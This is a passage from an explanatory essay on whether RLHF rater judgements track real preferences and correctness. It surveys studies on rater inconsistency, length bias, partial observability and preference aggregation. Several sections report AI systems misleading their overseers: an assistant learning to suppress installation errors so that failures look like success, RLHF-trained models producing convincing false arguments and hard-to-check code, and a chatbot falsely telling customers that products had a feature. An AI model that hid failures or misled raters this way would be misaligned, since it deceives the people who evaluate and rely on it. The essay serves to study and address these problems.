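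*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) offers the most sceptical reading of such findings. It draws on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random replies when asked the same political question months apart. A "non-attitude" is a reply from someone who has no opinion but has to say something. One participant in PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with chatbots, rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A "constructed preference" is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Another participant rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

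These examples were hand-picked, but more generally, when the same person rated two nearly identical exchanges in PRISM, the scores differed by 15 points or more in 20% of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many raters have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They are concerned about judgements about values, where clear differences are rarer.

In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people chose between pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. On one trial in five, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected. They noticed only 9% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, and then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

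This is good evidence that raters' explanations can be unreliable. It's weaker evidence that their original choices are unreliable, because they made those choices before the swap and a real labelling project would have stored them correctly. Someone can make a sensible choice between two unfamiliar texts and forget a minute later which was which.

For *PRISM-X* (2026), researchers went back to 530 PRISM participants after about 22 months and showed them what they had written about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. Broad wishes may be that stable, but people who will defend an answer they rejected a minute earlier may also endorse a reasonable paragraph presented as their own.

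### Length, formatting and tone

ChatGPT's trainers were not alone in preferring longer answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, measured this kind of effect in PRISM, where 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 models on a scale of 1 to 100. These people had written the prompts themselves, so they didn't have to guess what a stranger wanted. Among answers to the same prompt, length had the strongest link to the rating of the twelve features measured:

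| One standard deviation more of | Change in rating (points) |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.6 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.7 |
| Lists and headings | +1.9 |
| Words of caution | +0.1 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.1 |

Some of the link between length and ratings may reflect a real preference rather than bias. The median answer had 57 words, and many people may have wanted more. In written comments, at least 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, while 7% asked for a shorter one. Those who had asked for shorter answers also rewarded length less in later conversations, as we would expect if ratings reflect what people want. In later turns of a conversation, when both answers came from the same model, the link with length shrank to 1.8 points.

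Still, length seems to influence other judgements. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, but this perception had almost no link to the density of names and numbers, a rough measure of information.

Before their conversations, the participants said how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity. These priorities did not predict how much they rewarded the text features that Chen and colleagues had chosen to represent each quality. Participants who cared more about a quality did, however, give higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong in it. The effect was small, with a coefficient of about 0.9 on the 100-point scale, but it disappeared when the researchers deliberately mismatched priorities and qualities. So ratings partly reflect what people say they care about, though features that were not in the survey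 have a larger effect.

An answer's tone can hide its errors from raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of people rate the overall quality of answers and another group mark specific errors in them. Refusals lowered the overall score the most, much more than factual errors or contradictions of the source text. The researchers then told the models to answer either assertively or cautiously, without showing raters these instructions, and checked a sample of the answers themselves. Raters missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer.

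Ratings of quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show which causes which, since good answers may also sound more confident. Llama 2 13B, the only model that Hosking and colleagues singled out as trained with a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than the others at the same level of quality. They treat this as preliminary evidence that training on ratings makes models sound more confident.

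These leanings vary with the setting. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares several sets of human votes and finds that votes from a public arena, where visitors compare answers from two models, do not favour polite answers, unlike votes in the other datasets. They don't much favour less harmful answers either. A reward model trained on arena votes would therefore score answers somewhat differently from one trained on paid raters' judgments.

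### Who rates now

The 19 InstructGPT raters who replied to a voluntary survey mostly enjoyed the work and thought the pay fair, though some found it repetitive. Developers now buy much of this data from specialist companies. Lambert describes a smaller contract as costing about $500,000 and running for six weeks, with weekly deliveries and an intricate document of instructions and corner cases. Buyers expect to discard more of the early batches, while both sides are still working out what they want. Over those weeks, the raters learn the buyer's standard, among other things.

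The workers increasingly have professional training. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a second job and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Mercor, a data company, says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026). Advertised pay varies widely. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed work in law, medicine and finance at $300 an hour on one platform and $24 on another.

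The same feature describes a worker it calls Katya, who had lost her marketing job to AI. Mercor required her to install monitoring software. She never learned whose model she was training, and her first project stopped two days after she started. The next offer came on a Sunday evening, with an induction 45 minutes after signing. The task was to assess conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America, a union with an interest in the matter, lists low pay, time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among the conditions of US data workers.

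Such conditions could encourage hasty choices, and a worker who fears losing access to projects has a reason to choose what the reviewer will approve. The evidence above doesn't measure how these conditions affect the labels.

On Katya's first project, she and several hundred others wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made an answer ideal, rather than choosing between answers. According to the feature, AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professional criteria of this kind, after finding that chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but weren't reliable enough. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out a related problem with ratings, that a judge with only two options can pick the right one for a bad reason. In the study, AI judges that picked the correct answer often gave a flawed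 critique, in 26% of cases for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training such judges to match people's written critiques as well as their choices gave better results. Written reasons carry more information than a click, although Wu's experiment suggests some caution in treating them as the true causes of a choice.

### Preferences as a target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that raters' preferences would be a poor thing to aim at even if raters had plenty of time and no instructions to follow. The paper criticizes the "preferentist" approach, which takes preferences as basic and treats a well-behaved AI system as one that satisfies them.

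Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people build a preference from their values and reasons when they face a choice. In the landlord example, a rater has to weigh brevity against legal protection. There may be no fact about how much of one is worth how much of the other until the rater has to decide, and perhaps not even then. A score forces the two onto one scale. The researchers think a single scale is acceptable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to make such trades, but not for a general-purpose assistant.

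They also object to treating human errors as random slips, as the Bradley–Terry formula does. Real errors are often systematic, since people respond to how a question is framed and anchor on numbers they have just seen. Adding known biases to the model helps only if the list is complete. Biases are also hard to infer from people's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the same behaviour fits both a person who pursues certain goals imperfectly and a person who works against their own goals, and that a preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second.

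Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an assistant with standards that suit its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. InstructGPT's raters already had a written account of what a good assistant does, and on this view their ratings are judgements of whether an answer meets it. That makes constructed preferences less of a worry, because raters can judge an answer against a standard without having had an opinion about it beforehand. This view also gives up the second premise, since the ratings would get their authority from the standard. In InstructGPT's case, the researchers wrote that standard without negotiating it with the people affected.

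### Which errors average out

Defenders of ratings reply to much of the evidence above that random errors average out over the tens of thousands of comparisons a reward model learns from. Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this argument. They count choosing A over B in 75% of contexts as a weak preference, and say that training on it can be reasonable.

The reply works for random errors but not for errors that favor the same kind of answer. Suppose 60% of careful raters would prefer a short answer to a long one, and one rater in five is careless. If the careless raters click at random, the short answer gets 58% of the votes (four fifths of 60%, plus half of the remaining fifth). It still wins, and more ratings make that result more certain. If the careless raters all click on the longer answer, the short one gets 48% and loses, and more ratings only make the wrong result more certain.

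Hard optimisation makes the difference larger. With β = 0.1 and two answers that start out equally likely, the exact solution from the previous section gives the short answer 98% of the time with careful votes, 96% with random clicking, and 31% with the lean towards length.

A reward model's training data seldom includes many votes on the same pair, so the model mostly averages across different pairs with similar features. Mouse slips, passing moods and one rater's odd reading of a prompt mostly cancel out if they are unrelated to any feature the model can detect. A liking for length, lists or a confident tone doesn't cancel out, because it shifts ratings in the same direction across many pairs. The same is true of a rule in the instructions, the effect of a question's wording, or a misreading of users' intentions that most raters share.

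Experiments with reversed labels partly support this. Wu reversed random labels in a public dataset and found that a small reward model still ranked more than 61% of pairs correctly when 30% of the labels were reversed. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps did far more damage. Wu takes this as a warning because raters are least sure about close calls. But an unsure rater gets a close call wrong about half the time, while the experiment reversed every one of them, which is a systematic error. A model trained with half the labels reversed, which leaves no information in them, still gave scores that tended to follow length.

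Inconsistent raters may also lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores that were on average 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this link may exist only because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

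Developers can correct a bias in ratings only if they know about it. Lambert considers wordiness and formatting habits easier to detect and reduce than sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, which instructions to raters often don't cover. A program can count words and bullet points, but finding out how often raters misjudge what another person wanted would require asking that person.

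## Whether raters can tell which answer is better

The third premise is that raters can tell a correct answer from one that only seems correct. A rater who wants the correct answer can still pick the wrong one, because raters judge answers by how they appear to them. Training therefore favours answers that only seem right as well as answers that are right. This premise concerns only whether raters can notice errors, so a rater who sees an error but likes the answer for agreeing with them is a separate problem.

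### A hidden error

Suppose a user asks for a program that adds up the expenses in a spreadsheet, where someone has typed a few amounts in an unusual format. The assistant could give any of three answers, each showing the program and what it printed:

- A stops at the first unusual amount and prints an error message.
- B skips the unusual amounts without a warning and prints a total that is too low.
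- C reads every amount and prints the correct total.

B is worse for the user than A, because A's error message at least shows that something is wrong. But a rater with no time to run the code sees an error in A and a tidy total in B. If 30% of raters notice the skipped amounts and choose A, while the other 70% choose B, training with a low β makes the model give B almost every time.

When raters compare B with C, the 30% who notice the problem choose C, and the rest see two tidy totals and choose at random, so C wins 65% of the time. At β = 0.1, training on these choices multiplies the odds of C against B by about 490. If the reference model writes C as often as B, the trained policy gives C 99.8% of the time. If the task is so hard that the reference model writes C once for every 10,000 times it writes B, the policy gives C only about 5% of the time. The same raters therefore train the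 assistant to give correct answers on tasks it can already do fairly often, but answers that only look correct on tasks it can hardly do at all.

### Seeing only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF learns when raters see only part of what an AI system did, a condition known as partial observability. For example, ChatGPT may read web pages that the user never sees, and the user still rates the answer. In the theory, a rater sees a log and forms a belief about what happened, which assigns a probability to each possible course of events. The rater values the log at the average value of those events:

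$$G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid o(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

Here $s$ is what really happened, $o(s)$ is the log it produced, $B$ is the rater's belief and $G$ is the true value of a course of events. The rater compares logs according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Standard RLHF and DPO both assume the rater saw everything, so they learn the apparent value $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$ instead of $G$.

Raters overestimate a result when its apparent value is above its true value, and underestimate it in the opposite case. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with the truly best one:

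- **Deceptive inflation:** raters overestimate the policy's results by more on average, and the results look better to them.
- **Overjustification:** raters underestimate the policy's results by less on average, but the results are truly worse.

Suppose training finds a policy that looks better to raters than the best policy does, but is worse. If the same events always produce the same log, this policy must show at least one of the two failures, because apparent value equals true value plus overestimation minus underestimation. A policy with a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

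In the paper's example of deceptive inflation, an assistant tries to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. It can discard error messages by adding a standard suffix to the command. If it does this and the installation fails, CUDA doesn't appear in the log, and the rater can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. Suppose a visible failure is worth −2, a hidden failure −5, and no attempt 0. A rater who thinks there is a 30% chance of a hidden failure values this log at −1.5, which is better than the −2 for a visible failure. The assistant therefore learns to discard error messages, unless the rater puts the chance above 40%.

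In the example of overjustification, an assistant installs NumPy, a mathematics package whose installation prints nothing when it succeeds. The assistant can also ask for a detailed log, which the user would rather not read. If the rater suspects that an empty log means the assistant skipped the installation, the assistant learns to produce the detailed log. Some of the long explanations that raters reward in chat answers may arise in a similar way, though Lang and colleagues don't test this.

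Telling raters to be more sceptical would not fix both examples, because they should be more suspicious of a log that shows no errors in the first and less suspicious of one in the second. They would have to know how often this particular assistant hides failures and how often it skips steps. If they knew its policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true value would be equal on average. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and the policy also keeps changing during training.

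A developer could instead correct for what raters believe, but even perfect knowledge of those beliefs can leave some uncertainty about what raters value. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant discarded error messages, so comparisons give only an average value for the two cases, and more data would not show how much the rater minds the discarding. In the NumPy example, the comparisons do contain enough information to resolve the uncertainty. In four small simulations, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that corrected for the simulated rater's beliefs found it three times, once by luck.

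Real raters differ in their beliefs and don't have a belief about every detail of what a program did. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what raters expect about the few features that matter to them, and *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this approach.

### Wrong answers that people approve

The theory shows that RLHF can create an incentive to mislead. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes small language models better at fooling people.

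In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired through Upwork had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right, though reading all of it would take most people about 15 minutes. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run it. In both tasks, raters earned more money for correct judgements.

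For the questions, the team trained with two different reward models. One had learned from votes in a public chatbot arena and the other from people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, the reward was whether the code passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. A pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own, 2.4 per program on average. Real accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases, but approval rose:

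| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judged arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Less effort by the evaluators doesn't explain the change, because they used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds) than on the earlier model's (540 seconds). The trained model's false arguments were more consistent, its invented evidence was more convincing, and its programs were harder to read. In one case, its program passed every test that an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier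 model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and its mistake was easy to find.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training on the questions could hardly reward correct answers. The code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, which by GPT-4o's estimate left too little information to determine the answer in 86–88% of cases. The reward model received none of the passage. A policy trained this way can't learn which answer is right, though it can still learn to argue well.

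Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the arena-based reward model, but supplied the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had stayed near 50%, which is chance with two options. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the score rose.

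Wen's team told the critics that the limited information was part of the design, because real raters often have limited information too. This is a reasonable defence of a reward model that can't check a long passage, but it is less convincing for the assistant, which would normally have the text that a question is about. The paper also doesn't mention the cuts, and presents the training as standard.

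The criticism therefore greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF had this effect. The finding about people is harder to dismiss, because the evaluators approved more wrong answers, and arguments trained to satisfy a reward model also persuaded them. The programming result also seems less affected, since the code cut only about a third of the problem descriptions and the two tests at least measured something related to correctness. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or the programming experiment, and they don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. After their corrected training, 28% of answers were still wrong, and their experiment doesn't show whether those answers had become more convincing.

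Both experiments used models far weaker than today's, so their percentages can't be assumed to hold for current ones. More recently, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, studied the narrower question of whether people can recognise the right answer when a current model gets it wrong. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks such as checking facts, detecting lies by a model and spotting unsafe plans. The majority answer of three raters was right 62.5% of the time, against 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet model. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, the raters were right only 36.7% of the time. The researchers chose tasks that models find difficult, so people would do better on ordinary chat answers. Still, questions that are hard for the model tend to be hard for raters too, and those are the questions where raters' corrections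 would be most useful for training.

### Experts with time and tools

One response is to hire better raters and give them more time. Wen's materials give some support for this, since the reference answers to the reading questions came from three to five people working without a time limit. For those questions, the evaluators mainly lacked time.

But raters can miss errors even when they have time to look for them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested contractors from the pool that supplied ChatGPT's training data. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes to review each answer. They could run the code and look things up in manuals. Even so, AI models caught far more of the bugs that other contractors had planted. The researchers attribute this mostly to the human reviewers' shorter reviews,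 then to gaps in their knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. The comparison may understate how well people in general can find bugs, because the contractors who planted them had tried to make them subtle, and McAleese and colleagues think that some people could have outperformed the models.

Spending fifty minutes on each of the roughly 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data would take 27,500 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work for one person. Shi and colleagues found that raters' answers weren't consistently more accurate in conditions where they took much longer.

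A developer who uses experts still has to trust that they know enough about the case they are rating. Running the code helps only if someone tries an input that makes it fail. In the spreadsheet example, a rater who tests B on a few normal amounts will get the right total every time.

### AI critics as an aid

Checking a reported error is usually easier than finding one, so a model could point out possible faults and let the rater decide whether they are real. McAleese and colleagues built such a critic, CriticGPT, from a model in the GPT-4 family. Contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then rated critiques of the altered code, with the known bug as a reference, and the team used these ratings to train the critic with RLHF.

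On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. People who worked with CriticGPT found more problems than people working alone. They also reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone, partly because they often deleted its comments. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false ones, and the researchers don't know which balance would produce the best training data.

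The team also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person read its critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave such low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The gap probably overstates the critic's help, because the first figure covers only answers that the critic had flagged. Some raters may also have accepted a false criticism. McAleese and colleagues didn't train an assistant on the improved ratings, so they had to assume that catching more bugs would produce a better assistant.

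The way AI help is presented to raters makes a large difference. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that raters may always defer to an AI assistant that has "spoon-fed" them an answer with a persuasive explanation. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found this over-reliance when people checked sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. Raters relied on the fact-checker too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only its search results and quoted evidence helped them when it was right without hurting them when it was wrong.

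The best arrangement used the AI's verdict where its confidence was high and asked people about the rest. It was right 89.3% of the time with unaided raters and 91.3% when they saw the evidence. But as raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

Shi and colleagues tested two other kinds of help. In one, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason, in random order. In the other, Gemini split the question into parts and filled in most of them for the rater to review. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but raters corrected the models' errors much less often:

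| Help from | Raters right where the model was wrong, unaided | Raters right where the model was wrong, with help |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet (possible answers) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini (parts of the question) | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Where the models were right, the help raised raters' accuracy by 7.3 and 11.5 points. In training, this would be a bad trade, because the labels would look about as accurate as before but more of the remaining errors would be the model's own, which don't average out. The researchers caution that their comparison doesn't establish cause and effect. Neither kind of help was a critic that only points out faults, so the result doesn't refute McAleese and colleagues, but it does show why overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether an aid works.

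A developer who gives raters a critic model has to trust that the critic doesn't share the assistant's blind spots and that raters can recognise a false criticism. Raters can see the critic's reasons for faulting an answer, but its failure to find a fault is weak evidence that the answer is right. Having a model do the rating itself would raise further questions about the human's role.

### Feedback after the consequences

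Raters can also judge an answer after seeing its results. Someone who rates shopping advice at the end of a chat has to predict whether the purchase will turn out well, and the advice itself shapes that prediction. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose hindsight feedback, in which the rater learns the outcome before rating. Because waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes harmful, their method uses a model to simulate what the user would do and what would happen as a result.

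In the main experiment, a chatbot advised customers who wanted a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot could see the features of the three products, so the customer had to ask it about them. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the feature scored −1. Buying a product with the feature scored the lowest price of any such product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest one scored 1.

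The researchers trained small Llama models on the choices of a larger Llama model standing in for customers. Training on immediate feedback raised the simulated customers' satisfaction but lowered the real value of their decisions, eventually below zero. One model described two televisions as having 8K resolution when neither did. After training with hindsight, the model correctly answered that no product met the requirement.

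The team then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' ratings right after the chat are almost the same, so a developer with only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more truthful chatbot. The later ratings differ clearly. This is good evidence that people can judge advice much better once they know the result. It's weaker evidence about training on human feedback, because the training feedback came from a model and people took part only in the tests.

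Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcomes don't have to be accurate for the method to help. As long as the simulator isn't given the conversation, an assistant can't improve the simulated outcome by making false claims about a product, though the simulator's errors still affect what the assistant learns. In the shop, the simulator could check a table to see whether a television had the feature, but no such table exists for advice about a career or a lawsuit. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with many stages would need more elaborate simulations.

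Waiting for real outcomes avoids the need for a simulator, but many consequences take years to appear, and others never reach the rater. A buyer notices a missing feature when the television arrives, but the user who received program B may file the expenses with the wrong total and remain satisfied with the answer.

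## Whose preferences the score stands for

InstructGPT's reward model pooled the choices of about 40 people into one score. The fourth premise is that such a score can stand for many people, including people nobody asked. Ouyang and colleagues made a narrower claim for their own model, writing that they had aligned it to "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)" and not to human values in general.

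### The people behind InstructGPT

Of the 19 raters who answered OpenAI's survey, about three quarters were under 35, and none was 65 or older. Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up 22% each and Americans 17%, which is only three or four people per group. Nearly nine in ten had a university degree. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates to name the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to judge sensitive speech. More than 96% of the data was in English.

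The researchers wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. For most of the project, the customers whose prompts OpenAI used came from a waitlist that had started with its own employees. A customer's aims may also differ from those of its product's users. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants users to spend as much time as possible on a platform.

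The second group of raters liked InstructGPT about as much as the first group did, but both groups came from the same vendors, so their agreement is weak evidence of what anyone else would prefer.

Whether any of this is a fault depends on the raters' role, which developers rarely specify, as Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. In one role he describes, raters extend the designers' preferences to new cases the designers have no time to judge. A small team is fine for that, and it makes sense to pick candidates who agree with the researchers, as OpenAI did. The team's make-up becomes a problem when a developer wants the score to represent the preferences of users or the public.

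To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each, so the data seldom show where raters would have disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text mostly affects a minority group, ratings from members of that group should perhaps count for more, but the loss they used does not depend on who made each comparison.

### Strength of feeling

A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not by how much. Suppose a population values two answers like this:

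| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of people | 1 | 0.9 |
| 45% of people | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.945 |

If everyone picks the answer they value more, A wins 55% of comparisons. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives the two answers equally often, the trained policy gives A 88% of the time. Training therefore lowers the average value of the assistant's answers from about 0.75 to about 0.60, even though everyone chose honestly.

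*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a company that trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly better for most users but much worse for the students who need the grant to afford college.

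Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores rank answers by average value if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. That may be roughly true of small differences in wording, but it fails for the grant, because opinions about that answer vary much more than opinions about most others. They also prove that when people simply choose what they value more, no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

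One can object that the averages treat one person's 0.9 as the same amount as another's, and that a method that counts intensity gives the most weight to people with the most extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues concede that this "could be quite dangerous". So the table doesn't prove that the assistant should give B. But a developer who wanted to protect the 45% couldn't learn from these comparisons whether A harms them a great deal or hardly at all.

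### The Borda count

Fitting one score to the choices of a mixed group amounts to holding an election under a rule called the Borda count, after the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. For answers to a prompt, the equivalent is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the answer $y$ to a randomly drawn answer $z$:

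$$\mathrm{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y\text{ preferred to }z)\big]$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry scores rank answers in exactly this order, given unlimited data, evenly drawn pairs and a reward model that is free to score each answer separately. The proof is short in the version that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give in their survey. When the loss is at its lowest, a small change to the score of $y$ no longer reduces it, and this requires

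$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big]=\mathrm{Borda}(y)$$

The left side is the average win rate that the scores predict for $y$. It rises with $r(y)$, so the answer with the higher Borda count must also have the higher score.

With only two answers, the Borda winner is the majority's choice. With three it may not be. Suppose the comparisons also include a slightly weaker copy of A or of B, which everyone ranks just below the original:

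| Answers compared | Borda count of A | Borda count of B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 55% | 45% |
| A, B and a weaker copy of B | 55% | 72.5% |
| A, B and a weaker copy of A | 77.5% | 45% |

Nobody's opinion of A or B changes from row to row, but B wins in the middle row because it beats its own copy every time. This matters for language models, which often write the same answer several times in slightly different words. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but someone then has to decide which answers count as near-copies.

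Defenders of the Borda count point out that it favours answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable over answers that a narrow majority loves and the rest strongly dislike. Critics reply that this rewards blandness. Some developers change the rule, perhaps without noticing, by taking a majority vote on each pair before they fit the scores. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals an answer beats by a majority, and A wins in all three rows.

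A real reward model uses the same parameters to score every answer, so it can't set each score separately. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and colleagues that, under this constraint, a linear reward model can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the other. The proof constructs such a case but doesn't estimate how often it happens.

### Groups that the data cannot show

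If each rater supplies only one comparison, a developer cannot find the groups in the data and treat them separately. Suppose answers A and B each win half the time. The records look the same whether nobody cares which answer they get or half the population badly wants A and the other half badly wants B.

Suppose each person judges the same pair twice. People with no preference will give the same answer both times about half the time, while people with strong views will almost always do so. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of groups under fairly mild conditions. Raheja and Pochhi, summarising a different result, make the stronger claim that developers need rankings of three or more answers. Either way, the developer must record which judgements came from the same person. InstructGPT's raters ranked up to nine answers to a prompt,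 so the data existed, but the training pooled it across raters.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to detect disagreement without any record of who had rated what, using a reward model that returns a range of possible scores for each answer. They tested it on a public Anthropic dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, and they removed the labels showing which question each rater had faced. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored a "jailbroken" answer, which a user had tricked a chatbot into giving, above a safe one in 25% of cases, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness ratings. When the team judged answers by the low end of the range, the rate fell from 25% to 13%, and accuracy on helpfulness dropped by two points. The hidden difference in this test came from the raters' instructions and was unusually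 clear-cut. A developer can also learn from a wide range only that raters disagree, not who is on which side.

### How much value can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the average value that the best possible policy would achieve to the average value of the policy that the method learns. A distortion of 2 means that people may get, on average, half the value they could have had.

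In the paper's model, each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and follows a personal Bradley–Terry formula, choosing A over B with probability $\sigma\big(s\,(u(A)-u(B))\big)$. Here $u$ is the person's value for an answer and $s$ is how reliably people choose what they value more. (The paper calls $s$ β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.) Hesitation is useful because it makes people's choices reflect how strongly they prefer an answer. At $s=5$, the 55% who slightly prefer A choose it only 62% of the time, while the 45% who strongly prefer B almost never choose A, so B wins about 65% of comparisons. A wins a majority only if $s$ is above 23.

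Some loss remains, however. With one comparison per person and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. For RLHF with no KL penalty, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper limit equal to the square of the same expression:

| $s$ | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best guarantee of any method | Upper limit for RLHF without a KL penalty |
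|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

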